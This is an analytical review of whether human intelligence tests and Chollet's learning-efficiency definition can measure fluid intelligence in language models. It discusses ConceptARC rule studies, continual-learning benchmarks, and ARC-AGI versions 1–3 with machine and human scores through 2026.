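In the box game, players had to avoid reopening boxes that could no longer contain a token. People averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their earlier moves, so most of their difficulty was memory. The models always had the record, yet several scored near zero on the hardest version with images. The paper concludes that people struggle to hold information and models struggle to manipulate it. But GPT-5's score on an image version rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added text that contained no new information, so its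 main difficulty seems to have been reading the image.

The matrices had a similar problem. People had averaged 81% on the image version in an earlier study, but those who took the text version averaged 43 to 44%. Models did better on the text version than on the image version, and the best matched or beat people on it. Gf is supposed to be the same ability whether a puzzle uses shapes or letters. If changing the format can reverse the ranking of people and models, at least one version is measuring something besides Gf.

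Invariance also predicts that the same parts of a test will be hard for people and models. The order of difficulty for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro correlated with the human order at 0.72 and 0.79, about as well as people agreed with one another. For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative. This hints that some newer models are easier to compare with people, but the human sample was very small, and the same parts can be hard for people and models for different reasons.

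### The claim that CHC theory and language models are incompatible

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) goes much further and concludes that CHC theory cannot apply to language models at all. Reddy's evidence is that two methods of marking the same 1,800 answers gave results that correlated at only 0.175. One method accepted only an exact match with the expected answer, and the other used a language model as a judge.

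The marking is too unreliable to support this. The paper gives the example of a model that fails exact match because it answers "The capital of France is Paris" when the expected answer is "Paris". Yet its results show every model scoring 100% by exact match on the crystallised questions, where the judge gave them between 25% and 62%. The judge's instructions, as printed, award 1.0 for both correct and incorrect answers. GPT-5 has an estimated IQ of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 121, although the judge rated GPT-5 higher on all four abilities. The count of nine models is also wrong, because the list names one of them twice.

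Reddy argues that eight models could not all get perfect scores by chance, and puts the probability at about 10⁻¹²⁰. That calculation assumes the models guessed every answer by tossing a coin. A marking error is a far more likely explanation for the scores. The study's conclusion deserves no weight, because even with sound marking, a disagreement between two ways of marking would not show whether models' abilities have the structure that CHC theory describes.

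### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has looked for better evidence by studying the rules behind models' answers. The group uses ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-AGI-style grid puzzles whose rules involve simple concepts such as inside and outside.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. They then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. In one puzzle the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. The models received colours as numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the numbers were arbitrary,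 so numbering the colours differently could make the rule fail.

| | Correct grids, text | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, images | Intended rule stated, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% of the grids right, and only about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. With text, o3 slightly outscored people but found the intended rule less often. With images, the models often gave the right rule but failed to draw the grid, so their scores understated how often they found the right rule.

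The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify the rules behind about 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%, close to o3's. A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer, but in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the model's grid followed its stated rule.

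It is less clear that an unintended rule shows a lack of Gf. A solver who sees numbers has some reason to look for numerical patterns, and nobody has tested whether people given these puzzles as numbers would do the same. Finding a complicated pattern that fits every example is also a kind of reasoning. The unintended rules are better evidence that models do not share human assumptions about which patterns matter, such as a preference for rules about whole objects. If a test of Gf depends on those assumptions, a model can fail it because it lacks them.

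A solver that has understood a rule should be able to apply it to new grids and in other tasks. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few. Qwen3.5-27B, the best freely downloadable model tested, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Careless errors may explain part of the gap, since a solver that knew every rule but slipped on an average of one grid in ten would complete only 35% of the puzzles. The study had no human scores for comparison. It also found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced similar activity inside the model even when they looked different. This suggests that the model represents something more general than the details of each puzzle, though the study did not show that the model uses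 this representation to answer.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether models could use the rule behind each ARC-AGI puzzle in five ways. Models had to write the rule as a program, recognise examples that broke it, make a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output grid. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63 to 89% of the public puzzles in the normal way, but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1 to 8%.

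Some drop is expected, because a solver with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. Nobody measured how well people do on the five tests, and most of the models ran at low reasoning settings. Models also often contradicted their own rule even after writing it correctly as a program. This is more telling, because a person who can state a simple rule precisely can usually also recognise examples that break it. A correct answer was weaker evidence of the related skills in these models than it would be in a person.

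### Whether to stop using human tests

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating scores on human tests as measurements of human traits in AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. An intelligence test can likewise produce a score for anything that answers its questions. A person's score is meaningful because researchers have established how the questions relate to intelligence in people. In a machine, the questions may relate to intelligence differently, or the trait may not exist.

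Human tests also rely on assumptions that nobody needed to state. One, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, is that people have not memorised large parts of the internet. *On the Measure of Intelligence* pointed out in 2019 that developers can also program solutions to the types of question on a human test, as in the 960-line student project. It proposed keeping psychologists' methods for designing tests but writing new tests for machines.

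Tests designed for AI would not solve every problem. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled whether one model counts as an individual or a population, or what a representative sample of models would be. Both questions apply to these tests as well as to human ones. A test that works only for machines also cannot show whether they rank below people, because that comparison needs a test that works for both.

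Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, takes a milder position. Researchers may use human concepts such as reasoning, but they should first set out the network of relations that Cronbach and Meehl called for, known as a nomological network. Freiesleben's procedure has four steps:

1. Specify how reasoning relates to narrower tasks and to other abilities, with CHC theory as a starting point.
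2. Build and check a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism.
3. Combine these into a reasoning score and test the predicted relations across many models. Reasoning should correlate with working memory, for example, but not with emotional intelligence.
4. If the predictions fail, revise the benchmarks or the theory.

The last step is difficult because a failed prediction does not show whether the theory or the benchmark is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since the design of AI benchmarks is still immature. The combination of very high digit spans and very poor matrix scores supports this advice, because it may reflect how the models received the digits and the pictures rather than a failure of the theory.

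The third step needs more care with machines than with people. Since scores on almost all benchmarks rise together, a positive correlation between reasoning and working memory would prove little. Finding no correlation where the theory predicts none would be more informative. Scores on the neuropsychological battery's image matrices correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of unfamiliar puzzles, but at only 0.09 with an average of general benchmarks. A good test of Gf might well show this pattern. However, the 0.87 comes from six models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1.

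### What follows when a test fails

Fluid intelligence may still be meaningful in machines even if human tests don't measure it there. Invariance is a property of a particular test in particular groups. A mercury thermometer stops working below about −39°C, when the mercury freezes, but temperatures can still fall further. Human intelligence tests have also failed invariance checks between generations of people. Wicherts and colleagues' findings about rising scores cast doubt on comparing those generations, but not on whether the earlier ones had Gf. Sühr and colleagues say that a failure of invariance means either that the test is flawed or that the construct differs between the groups.

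This reply leaves open that machines might have Gf, but is not evidence that they do. If every test that works for people failed for machines and nobody could build a replacement, the concept would be useless for describing machines.

Invariance also matters more for some claims than for others. A test must measure the same thing in models and humans to support the claim that a model has an IQ of 125 or reasons worse than the average adult. Showing that a model can solve problems it has not learned to solve requires only a new problem and good reasons to rule out other explanations for its success. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are evidence of this ability even without a comparison with human norms.

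### What a valid machine test of Gf would need

A test that could support both kinds of claim would need new puzzles whose rules require little knowledge, and a way to separate reasoning from reading the puzzle. Researchers could present each puzzle as both text and images, and add control questions that require the solver to read the grid but not to find a rule. A model that failed the controls in one format would get no reasoning score for that format.

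Psychologists who study babies and animals routinely use controls like these, and Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) describes Mitchell's case for adapting their methods to AI. Mitchell's warnings include Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof, but was reacting to small movements by the people watching. Investigators discovered this by having people ask questions whose answers they did not know. A similar control for ConceptARC would be to change the numbers that stand for the colours. A model that uses the intended rule should give the same answer in the new codes.

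The test should then check the rule on several new grids and in more than one kind of task. People would have to take the same versions as models, including the text ones, with the same access to notes and earlier moves. Researchers could see whether people and models find the same puzzles hard and make similar mistakes. This comparison would be a practical check on invariance, even for a single model.

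Researchers should give every model the same practice on the test's format beforehand, so that differences in familiarity matter less. They should also change a model's training or internal parts and see whether its scores change as the theory predicts. Borsboom's standard of validity requires the attribute to cause the scores, and experiments that check this are much easier to do on a model than on a person.

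## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Even a perfectly valid test of reasoning would not show how much preparation a score took. A solver that needed three examples could get the same score as one that needed three million. If fluid intelligence means efficiency in learning, this difference is what matters. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, formally defined intelligence this way in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. ARC Prize, which runs tests based on the paper, defines artificial general intelligence on its web page *ARC-AGI Series* as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. A machine could outperform people at everything they do and still fall short of this standard if it needed far more knowledge and practice than they did.

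### Why skill is not enough

Chollet's main argument is that developers can make a program more skilled at a task without making it more intelligent. They can write their own knowledge of the task into the program, as the builders of the chess computer Deep Blue did, or supply more training data. For example, a program could store a huge number of situations from a video game, each with the right action. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and repeat the action. With enough stored situations it would play very well, but it would be no better than before at handling situations unlike them.

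Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. It had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Skill is a better guide to intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that are also useful for other things. A chess program may have no such abilities, in which case the intelligence belongs to its programmers. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper used to write down a proof. The comparison fits Deep Blue better than a program that learns. Chollet accepts that a learning machine may be intelligent, but wants to know how efficiently it learns. Skill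 is still the right thing to measure if someone only wants the task done.

### The formula

In simplified form, Chollet's definition is

intelligence = average over tasks of [task value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Chollet separates the learner from the "skill program" it produces, such as a program for playing one game. The learner trains on a task, the skill program is then frozen, and its performance in new situations determines the skill. The version most useful for comparisons sets a fixed level of skill that counts as solving the task. Learners that reach this level only sometimes get a lower score.

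The other quantities depend on the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. I will call this program the solution and assume from here on that it is 1,000 bits (binary digits) long.

Priors are the share of the solution that the learner's starting state already supplies. If the solution takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch, and someone with a copy of the starting state could write it in 800, the priors are 0.2. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly counts, so a chess player is barely penalized for knowing French.

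Experience is the share that training supplies, summed over the training steps. It includes only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner. If a fast learner has absorbed everything useful after ten examples, another 90 add nothing to its experience. For a slow learner that needs all 100, every example adds to the total, because the same information is still new to it when repeated. Experience can therefore exceed 1, unlike priors.

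Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution found in neither the learner's starting state nor the shortest program that handles the training perfectly. Suppose a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". A very short rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails if the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If the shortest rule that fits the training also works on new points, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the learner's score.

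The average also depends on which tasks it includes and how much value each one is given. Chollet restricts it to tasks that matter to people and acknowledges that such choices are subjective. These choices can change the ranking. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple algorithm at finding the longest. An average of longest-route problems would make people look unintelligent.

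No general method can find the shortest program that solves a task, so nobody can calculate these quantities exactly. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests and hopes that researchers will find usable approximations.

### A worked example

Suppose a person and a machine reach the same skill on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the task value and the skill each be 1.

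| | Priors + experience | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.3 | 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2.0 |
| Machine, counting pretraining | 1.2 | 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5 |
| Machine, leaving pretraining out | 0.3 | 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2.0 |

The person is four times as intelligent as the machine, or exactly as intelligent, depending on whether pretraining counts.

Chollet's formula counts pretraining as experience if the learner is the untrained network with its learning rule. If the learner is the trained model, pretraining counts as part of its priors, because it shaped the model's starting state. Either way, whatever pretraining contributed to the solution goes into the denominator.

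Whether pretraining counts as priors or experience still affects the score. Difficulty covers only what the starting state does not supply, so it cannot be more than 1 minus the priors. In the example, pretraining accounts for 0.9 of the machine's total of 1.2. If that 0.9 counted as priors, the difficulty would be at most 0.1, and the score at most 0.1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.08. The score of 0.5 is possible only if pretraining counts mostly as experience.

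The same accounting applies to people. An adult attempting a puzzle brings a language, years of schooling and decades of looking at objects, and everything relevant from this has to fit into the person's 0.3. Comparing a model's whole training with the ten minutes an adult spends on the puzzle would be as lopsided as leaving out the model's pretraining.

Because priors are hard to measure, Chollet recommends comparing only systems that start with similar ones and can learn the same tasks to the same level of skill. The most intelligent system is then the one that needs the least experience to reach that level. According to the paper, a test that assumes only innate human knowledge should not be used on AI systems that start with more. Taken literally, this rule would exclude any pretrained language model whose training covered material relevant to the test.

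Chollet's rules for a fair comparison require that everyone can reach the same level, which also excludes the tasks on which machines have gone furthest beyond people. For example, AI systems were the first to prove that VP ≠ VNP. The formula on its own gives a learner no credit for a task it cannot solve, so an AI system that proved this would outscore every mathematician who had tried and failed. With such tasks excluded, the comparison can show only who learns more efficiently on tasks where people also succeed.

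### Whether pretraining is more like childhood or evolution

Children encounter far less language than language models are trained on. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Companies with the strongest models rarely disclose how much text they use, but Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so that is more than 200,000 times the child's total.

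If pretraining corresponds to childhood, a language model is a very slow learner. The comparison is reasonable because pretraining supplies vocabulary, facts and school subjects, all of which people have to learn during their lives. *Defining Intelligence* adds that people can often form a new concept from a single example.

People who compare pretraining to evolution reply that a child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a network starts with random parameters. Chollet draws on the theory of core knowledge, which holds that people are born with a grasp of small numbers and simple geometry, and with the expectation that objects hold together and persist and that agents pursue goals. A model has to learn all of this from its data. On this view, it is fair to compare a child's learning with what a model learns after pretraining, often from a handful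 of examples in its input.

Chollet answers in a footnote to *On the Measure of Intelligence* that evolution passes on very little information. Genes can encode only what affects survival and stays the same for a very long time, and most core knowledge is common to many species. The size of the human genome supports this. Its roughly three billion letters, at two bits each, come to about 750 megabytes, while the text used to train Qwen3 would fill something like 100 terabytes.

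Even a short message can take great effort to discover, and evolution tested its message on an enormous number of organisms. Chollet's formula ignores that effort because it defines priors as the relevant information in the learner's starting state, however it got there. But a defender of language models can use the same rule. If the trained model is the learner, its priors are whatever its parameters contain about the task, even if training took trillions of tokens.

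The formula also leaves out irrelevant information, so the ratio of 200,000 is a poor estimate of the ratio between the model's denominator and the child's. Most of a model's training text is irrelevant to any one task, and the model learns dozens of languages and professions from it, while the child learns one or two languages. Words are also only part of a child's experience. *Defining Intelligence* describes a network that learned which words go with which objects from recordings of one child's everyday view. Matching words to objects is a small part of language, but the result suggests that some of the gap comes from the kind of data models receive.

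Chollet counts innate assumptions about how to learn, such as the expectation that causes precede effects, as part of the intelligence that a test should measure. He thinks a test needs to control only for knowledge about the world. If pretraining teaches a model how to learn from its input, then a test shouldn't control for that part of pretraining either. Nobody knows how large that part is, and Chollet concedes that the boundary between assumptions about how to learn and knowledge about the world is partly a matter of judgement.

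Pretraining therefore provides some of what people get from evolution and some of what they learn in childhood, and no one has worked out the proportions. Not counting it as experience at all is the hardest position to defend, because so much of what it teaches is plainly what people learn in childhood and at school. Chollet's definition very probably places current models below people in learning language. It probably does the same for other skills, but that depends on how much of pretraining was relevant, which no one has measured. Even specialised systems can need a lot of data. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winners of a 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to solve 24% of one set of grid puzzles.

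### Skills that disappear when a session ends

A model can learn an invented notation from its input, use it correctly for an hour and retain none of it in the next conversation. By Chollet's formula, it has still acquired a skill. The basic formula does not require the learner to remember anything between tasks, because the learner starts each task afresh and the only test is whether its frozen skill program can handle new situations in that task. Chollet mentions that researchers could extend the formula to learning over a lifetime.

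A person can score well on intelligence tests without being able to form lasting memories of new facts and events. Henry Molaison lost that ability after brain surgery in 1953, yet he continued to score above average.

Forgetting makes a learner less efficient in the long run. Suppose a skill takes 0.1 units of experience to learn. A person who remembers it needs that experience only once, while a model that has to relearn it in each of 50 sessions needs 5.0 units in total. Over a working life, a difference like this could matter more than how quickly either first learned the skill.

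Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience without losing what was useful before. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) distinguishes two ways to achieve it: changing the model's parameters, or leaving them fixed and saving notes, procedures and past cases in the harness. Deployed models mostly rely on the second. *The sleep framework* (Google Research, October 2026) says they "remain largely static" once in use, and proposes a sleep phase in which a model would absorb new facts into what it already knows.

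Measuring continual learning is difficult because a capable system may do well without learning anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once without. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (highest possible score − score without)

A system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have gained 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. One of the six tasks asks 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names. Prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. A system that works this out early needs fewer queries later, until a reorganisation halfway through makes some of its knowledge wrong.

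The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in its input, had a gain of 25.4%. Giving the same model a notepad to maintain lowered the gain to 18.2%, and the most expensive memory system had a gain of 8.6%. Models often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. The systems did learn from experience, but far less than the tasks allowed. A person might also fall well short of the highest possible score, since it is not a human score.

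*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that an agent had to pass in order. The models' parameters stayed fixed, but agents could save what they learned. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. *Continual Learning Exam* presents this as evidence that sustained learning is hard for current models. But an agent that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each level would pass about 46% of the levels and complete 24% of the tasks, because failing a level ends the task. If later levels are harder, the agents may have learned something, but the scores don't measure how much.

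The best-known problem with changing the parameters is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small model that had to learn to use tools, then answer financial questions, then biology questions. A method that rewrote only the model's instructions quickly improved its financial answers, but almost all of the improvement vanished after the biology stage. Only a method that used the model's previous version as a teacher finished with all three scores at or above where they began. But methods of that kind were poor at replacing outdated facts, which reinforcement learning did best. None of the eight was good at everything, although larger models might behave differently.

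In-context learning is therefore a real form of skill acquisition, and current models can do a lot of it. They mostly lack a dependable way to turn what they learn in context into lasting skill, as people routinely do.

### Achieving novel goals

The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai centre their definition on novelty and leave out efficiency. In *Defining Intelligence*, they define artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve novel goals using algorithms. They define human intelligence the same way, but with perception and thought in place of algorithms. "Maximal" means that best rather than typical performance counts. To measure it, they require a standardised task with objectively correct answers, and ideally the test-taker should not know what type of question to expect.

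Gignac and Szodorai distinguish intelligence from achievement, which is what someone has gained in a particular field through teaching or practice, and from expertise, which takes much more practice. Most adults can repeat about seven digits. Two students who practised for around 250 hours reached 68 and 82 digits, but nobody would conclude that they had become ten times as intelligent. In another study, practice with digits did not help people remember letters. Gignac and Szodorai classify bar exams as tests of achievement because candidates study for them, and they treat an AI system's performance on matrix puzzles the same way if it has trained on such puzzles.

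One objection to Chollet's definition is that learning is only one of many human abilities. In Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, learning efficiency is a fairly small part of the hierarchy of abilities. The time people need to see two lines to tell which is longer also correlates with more complex abilities at about −0.5, although the task involves hardly any learning. The objection is weaker than it looks because the critics and Chollet mean different things by learning. In tests of learning efficiency, people memorise names for faces or retell a story. Chollet's skill acquisition includes working out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle, which psychologists would call fluid reasoning.

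In 2024, Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the evidence pointed to artificial achievement and expertise rather than artificial intelligence. The proofs of 2026 make that conclusion hard to defend in general. Proving that VP ≠ VNP was a novel goal by any ordinary standard, and a computer could check the answer. The models had practised on a great deal of mathematics, so a strict critic could object that the type of problem was familiar. But every professional mathematician has had such practice too, and it would be strange to classify all their discoveries as mere expertise.

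Under this definition, current models have intelligence, and the size of their training sets counts against them only if the training covered the task. Whether they have less intelligence than people depends on how the models' best performances compare with people's on tasks new to both. In research mathematics, some of the models' best performances are already better than people's.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources

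*Defining Intelligence* reports that the computer scientist Pei Wang calls a system intelligent if it processes information and can adapt to its surroundings with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang and Chollet are both interested in what a system does without everything it needs, but Chollet measures how little a learner uses, while Wang requires the system to work with too little. A program that looks up every answer in a complete table would not qualify as intelligent under Wang's definition, because it never lacks knowledge.

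Gignac and Szodorai approve of Wang's reference to insufficient knowledge, which they take to imply novelty. They think adaptation is too broad, since skin adapts to sunlight by tanning and birds migrate partly by instinct. Tanning is a poor counterexample because skin does not process information in Wang's sense. Migration is a better one, although a bird following a fixed instinct would show its species' adaptation more than its own.

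Wang's definition gives no scale, so it cannot produce a ranking like the one in the worked example. How it applies to current models depends on what counts as the system. A language model on its own adapts within a conversation, often with incomplete information and always with limited computing power, but returns to the same state afterwards. With a harness that saves what it has learned, it adapts for longer, though not yet reliably. People adapt continually to surroundings nobody has prepared for them, and keep much of what they learn. The definition therefore places current models below people if adaptation has to last. If adapting within a single task is enough, it gives no general reason to rank models lower, and only a comparison on particular tasks could justify doing so.

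## What the ARC-AGI tests measure and how machines score on them

Nobody can calculate the quantities in Chollet's formula, so in 2019 he published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus as a practical substitute. It has since grown into three tests called ARC-AGI. The puzzles require little besides core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects hold together, and each shows its rule through only a few examples. A solver therefore has to learn something new from very little evidence. For years people did far better on the puzzles than machines, but by December 2026 the best models outscored the average person on all three versions, and most of the dispute was about what those scores mean.

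### How a puzzle works

A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the input into the output in every pair, and the solver has to apply it to a new input. Grids can be up to 30 cells by 30, in ten colours. A language model usually receives them as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 3 for green and 4 for yellow. A very small pair might look like this:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
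| 0 3 3 3 0 | 0 3 3 3 0 |
| 0 3 0 3 0 | 0 3 4 3 0 |
| 0 3 3 3 0 | 0 3 3 3 0 |

The rule behind the first pair could be that the middle cell of the grid turns yellow, that any black cell between two green ones does, or that yellow fills any area enclosed by green. Suppose a second pair contains two green rings, one with a gap at the top, and only the complete ring has yellow inside. Neither ring is in the middle of the grid, and the cell inside the broken ring stays black even though it has green to its left and right, so only the rule about enclosed areas fits both pairs. The solver then gets a new input, perhaps with five green shapes of different sizes, and has to draw the entire output, where one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and ARC Prize now allows two.

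An ARC-AGI solver has to construct the answer, whereas someone who guesses on a multiple-choice matrix test will sometimes be right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* lists this among the differences from Raven's matrices, along with ARC-AGI's heavier demand for search. Matrix tests also reuse a small number of rules, which a programmer could write down in advance. *On the Measure of Intelligence* explains that Chollet tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI by including hundreds of varied puzzles, most of them not generated by a program, and by keeping some secret from developers.

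Anyone can see the public puzzles. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves a fully private set for its annual competition, in which entries run offline.

### What versions 2 and 3 added

Able people could solve more than 97% of version 1 without much effort. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), machines could therefore reach the maximum score with fluid intelligence well below the top of the human range.

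Version 2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but makes the rules interact. A puzzle may require several steps in order, or its rule may depend on context. For example, shapes with a red border might move left and shapes with a blue border right. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes how AI systems fixed on surface patterns in such puzzles and missed what determined which rule applied. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, reports average human solving times of about 30 seconds for version 1 and 300 seconds for version 2.

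Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block move, find that it stops at walls, and notice that a door changes colour when the block crosses a certain tile. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

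The designers also needed the games to differ from one another and from existing video games. As a practical check, they asked whether one program could solve two games and be at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC Prize scores version 3 by how many actions a player needs, compared with people who were also playing for the first time. In simplified form,

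level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

with a maximum of 115%. If the human figure is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%. The test stops a model that reaches five times the human figure. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last has five times the weight of the first. The score for a game also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the model completed.

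A model can therefore finish all five levels and still score only 25%, if it always takes twice as many actions as people. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, because (1 + 2 + 3)/15 is 0.4.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so the score excludes reasoning between moves and anything that happened in training. In the terms of Chollet's formula, it covers experience with the new task but not the knowledge and skills the player already had. A model that scores 100% learns unfamiliar games from about as little play as people do, but the score does not measure whether it is as efficient as people once its pretraining is included.

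### Machine scores from 2020 to December 2026

The best program in the first competition on version 1, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of ready-made operations. By 2024 the best competition score was 53.5%, thanks to test-time training, in which a network adjusts its parameters on a puzzle's examples before answering. Scores then rose quickly with OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 98.5% on the semi-private puzzles, according to ARC Prize.

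Version 2 was harder for machines than version 1. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, o3 scored 3% on version 2 in spring 2025, although the same model had scored 41% on version 1 at a low reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% on version 2 by December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. The best score by an offline entry in the competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in results released on 4 December 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

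On version 3 the harness makes a large difference. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A provider's adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the earlier parts of a long game. These are scores on the semi-private games in 2026:

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
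| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Faisal. ARC Prize's results table gives 97.7% without naming the harness, but that score is so far above the standard one that it presumably came from an adapter. If so, Claude leads on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with adapters. The order of the top two models would then depend on the software around them.

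### What people score

ARC Prize reports human scores of 98% on version 1 and 100% on versions 2 and 3, but none of these figures is an average.

| Version | People tested | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,729, online | 64% of the public evaluation puzzles |
| 2 | About 400, in person | About 53% of the semi-private puzzles |
| 3 | 458, in person | 42% of attempts at the public games completed every level |

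The 98% on version 1 is the score of one of two people who tried the private puzzles. The other scored 97%. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested a much larger group, made up of online workers, on all 800 public puzzles. Early participants got ten puzzles each, and later ones got five. With three attempts per puzzle, people averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the harder evaluation puzzles. With two attempts, as ARC Prize now allows, the evaluation average was 60%. About 17% of those who tried evaluation puzzles solved none, while 34% solved every one they tried. Yet 790 of the 800 puzzles were each solved by at least one person.

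For version 2, ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so the 100% human score means that at least two people solved every puzzle. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates from a chart in ARC Prize's paper that, on average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each semi-private puzzle solved it, which puts the average human score at 53% at most. ARC Prize has elsewhere given the average as 60%, without making clear which puzzles that covers.

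A rule that at least two people must solve a puzzle is easy to satisfy. If each person has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two out of ten solve it is 85%. Most puzzles that 70% of people fail would therefore still count as solvable by humans.

Version 3 uses the same rule. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco, where members of the public earned about $130 plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game and no instructions. In the published results for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts reached the end. All 10 players who tried the easiest game completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried the hardest did.

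The scoring formula uses the median number of actions among players who completed the level, so people who got stuck do not affect it. ARC Prize previously used the second-best player's count but found that one lucky early choice could distort the comparison. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but 48% fits well with the share of attempts that reached the end.

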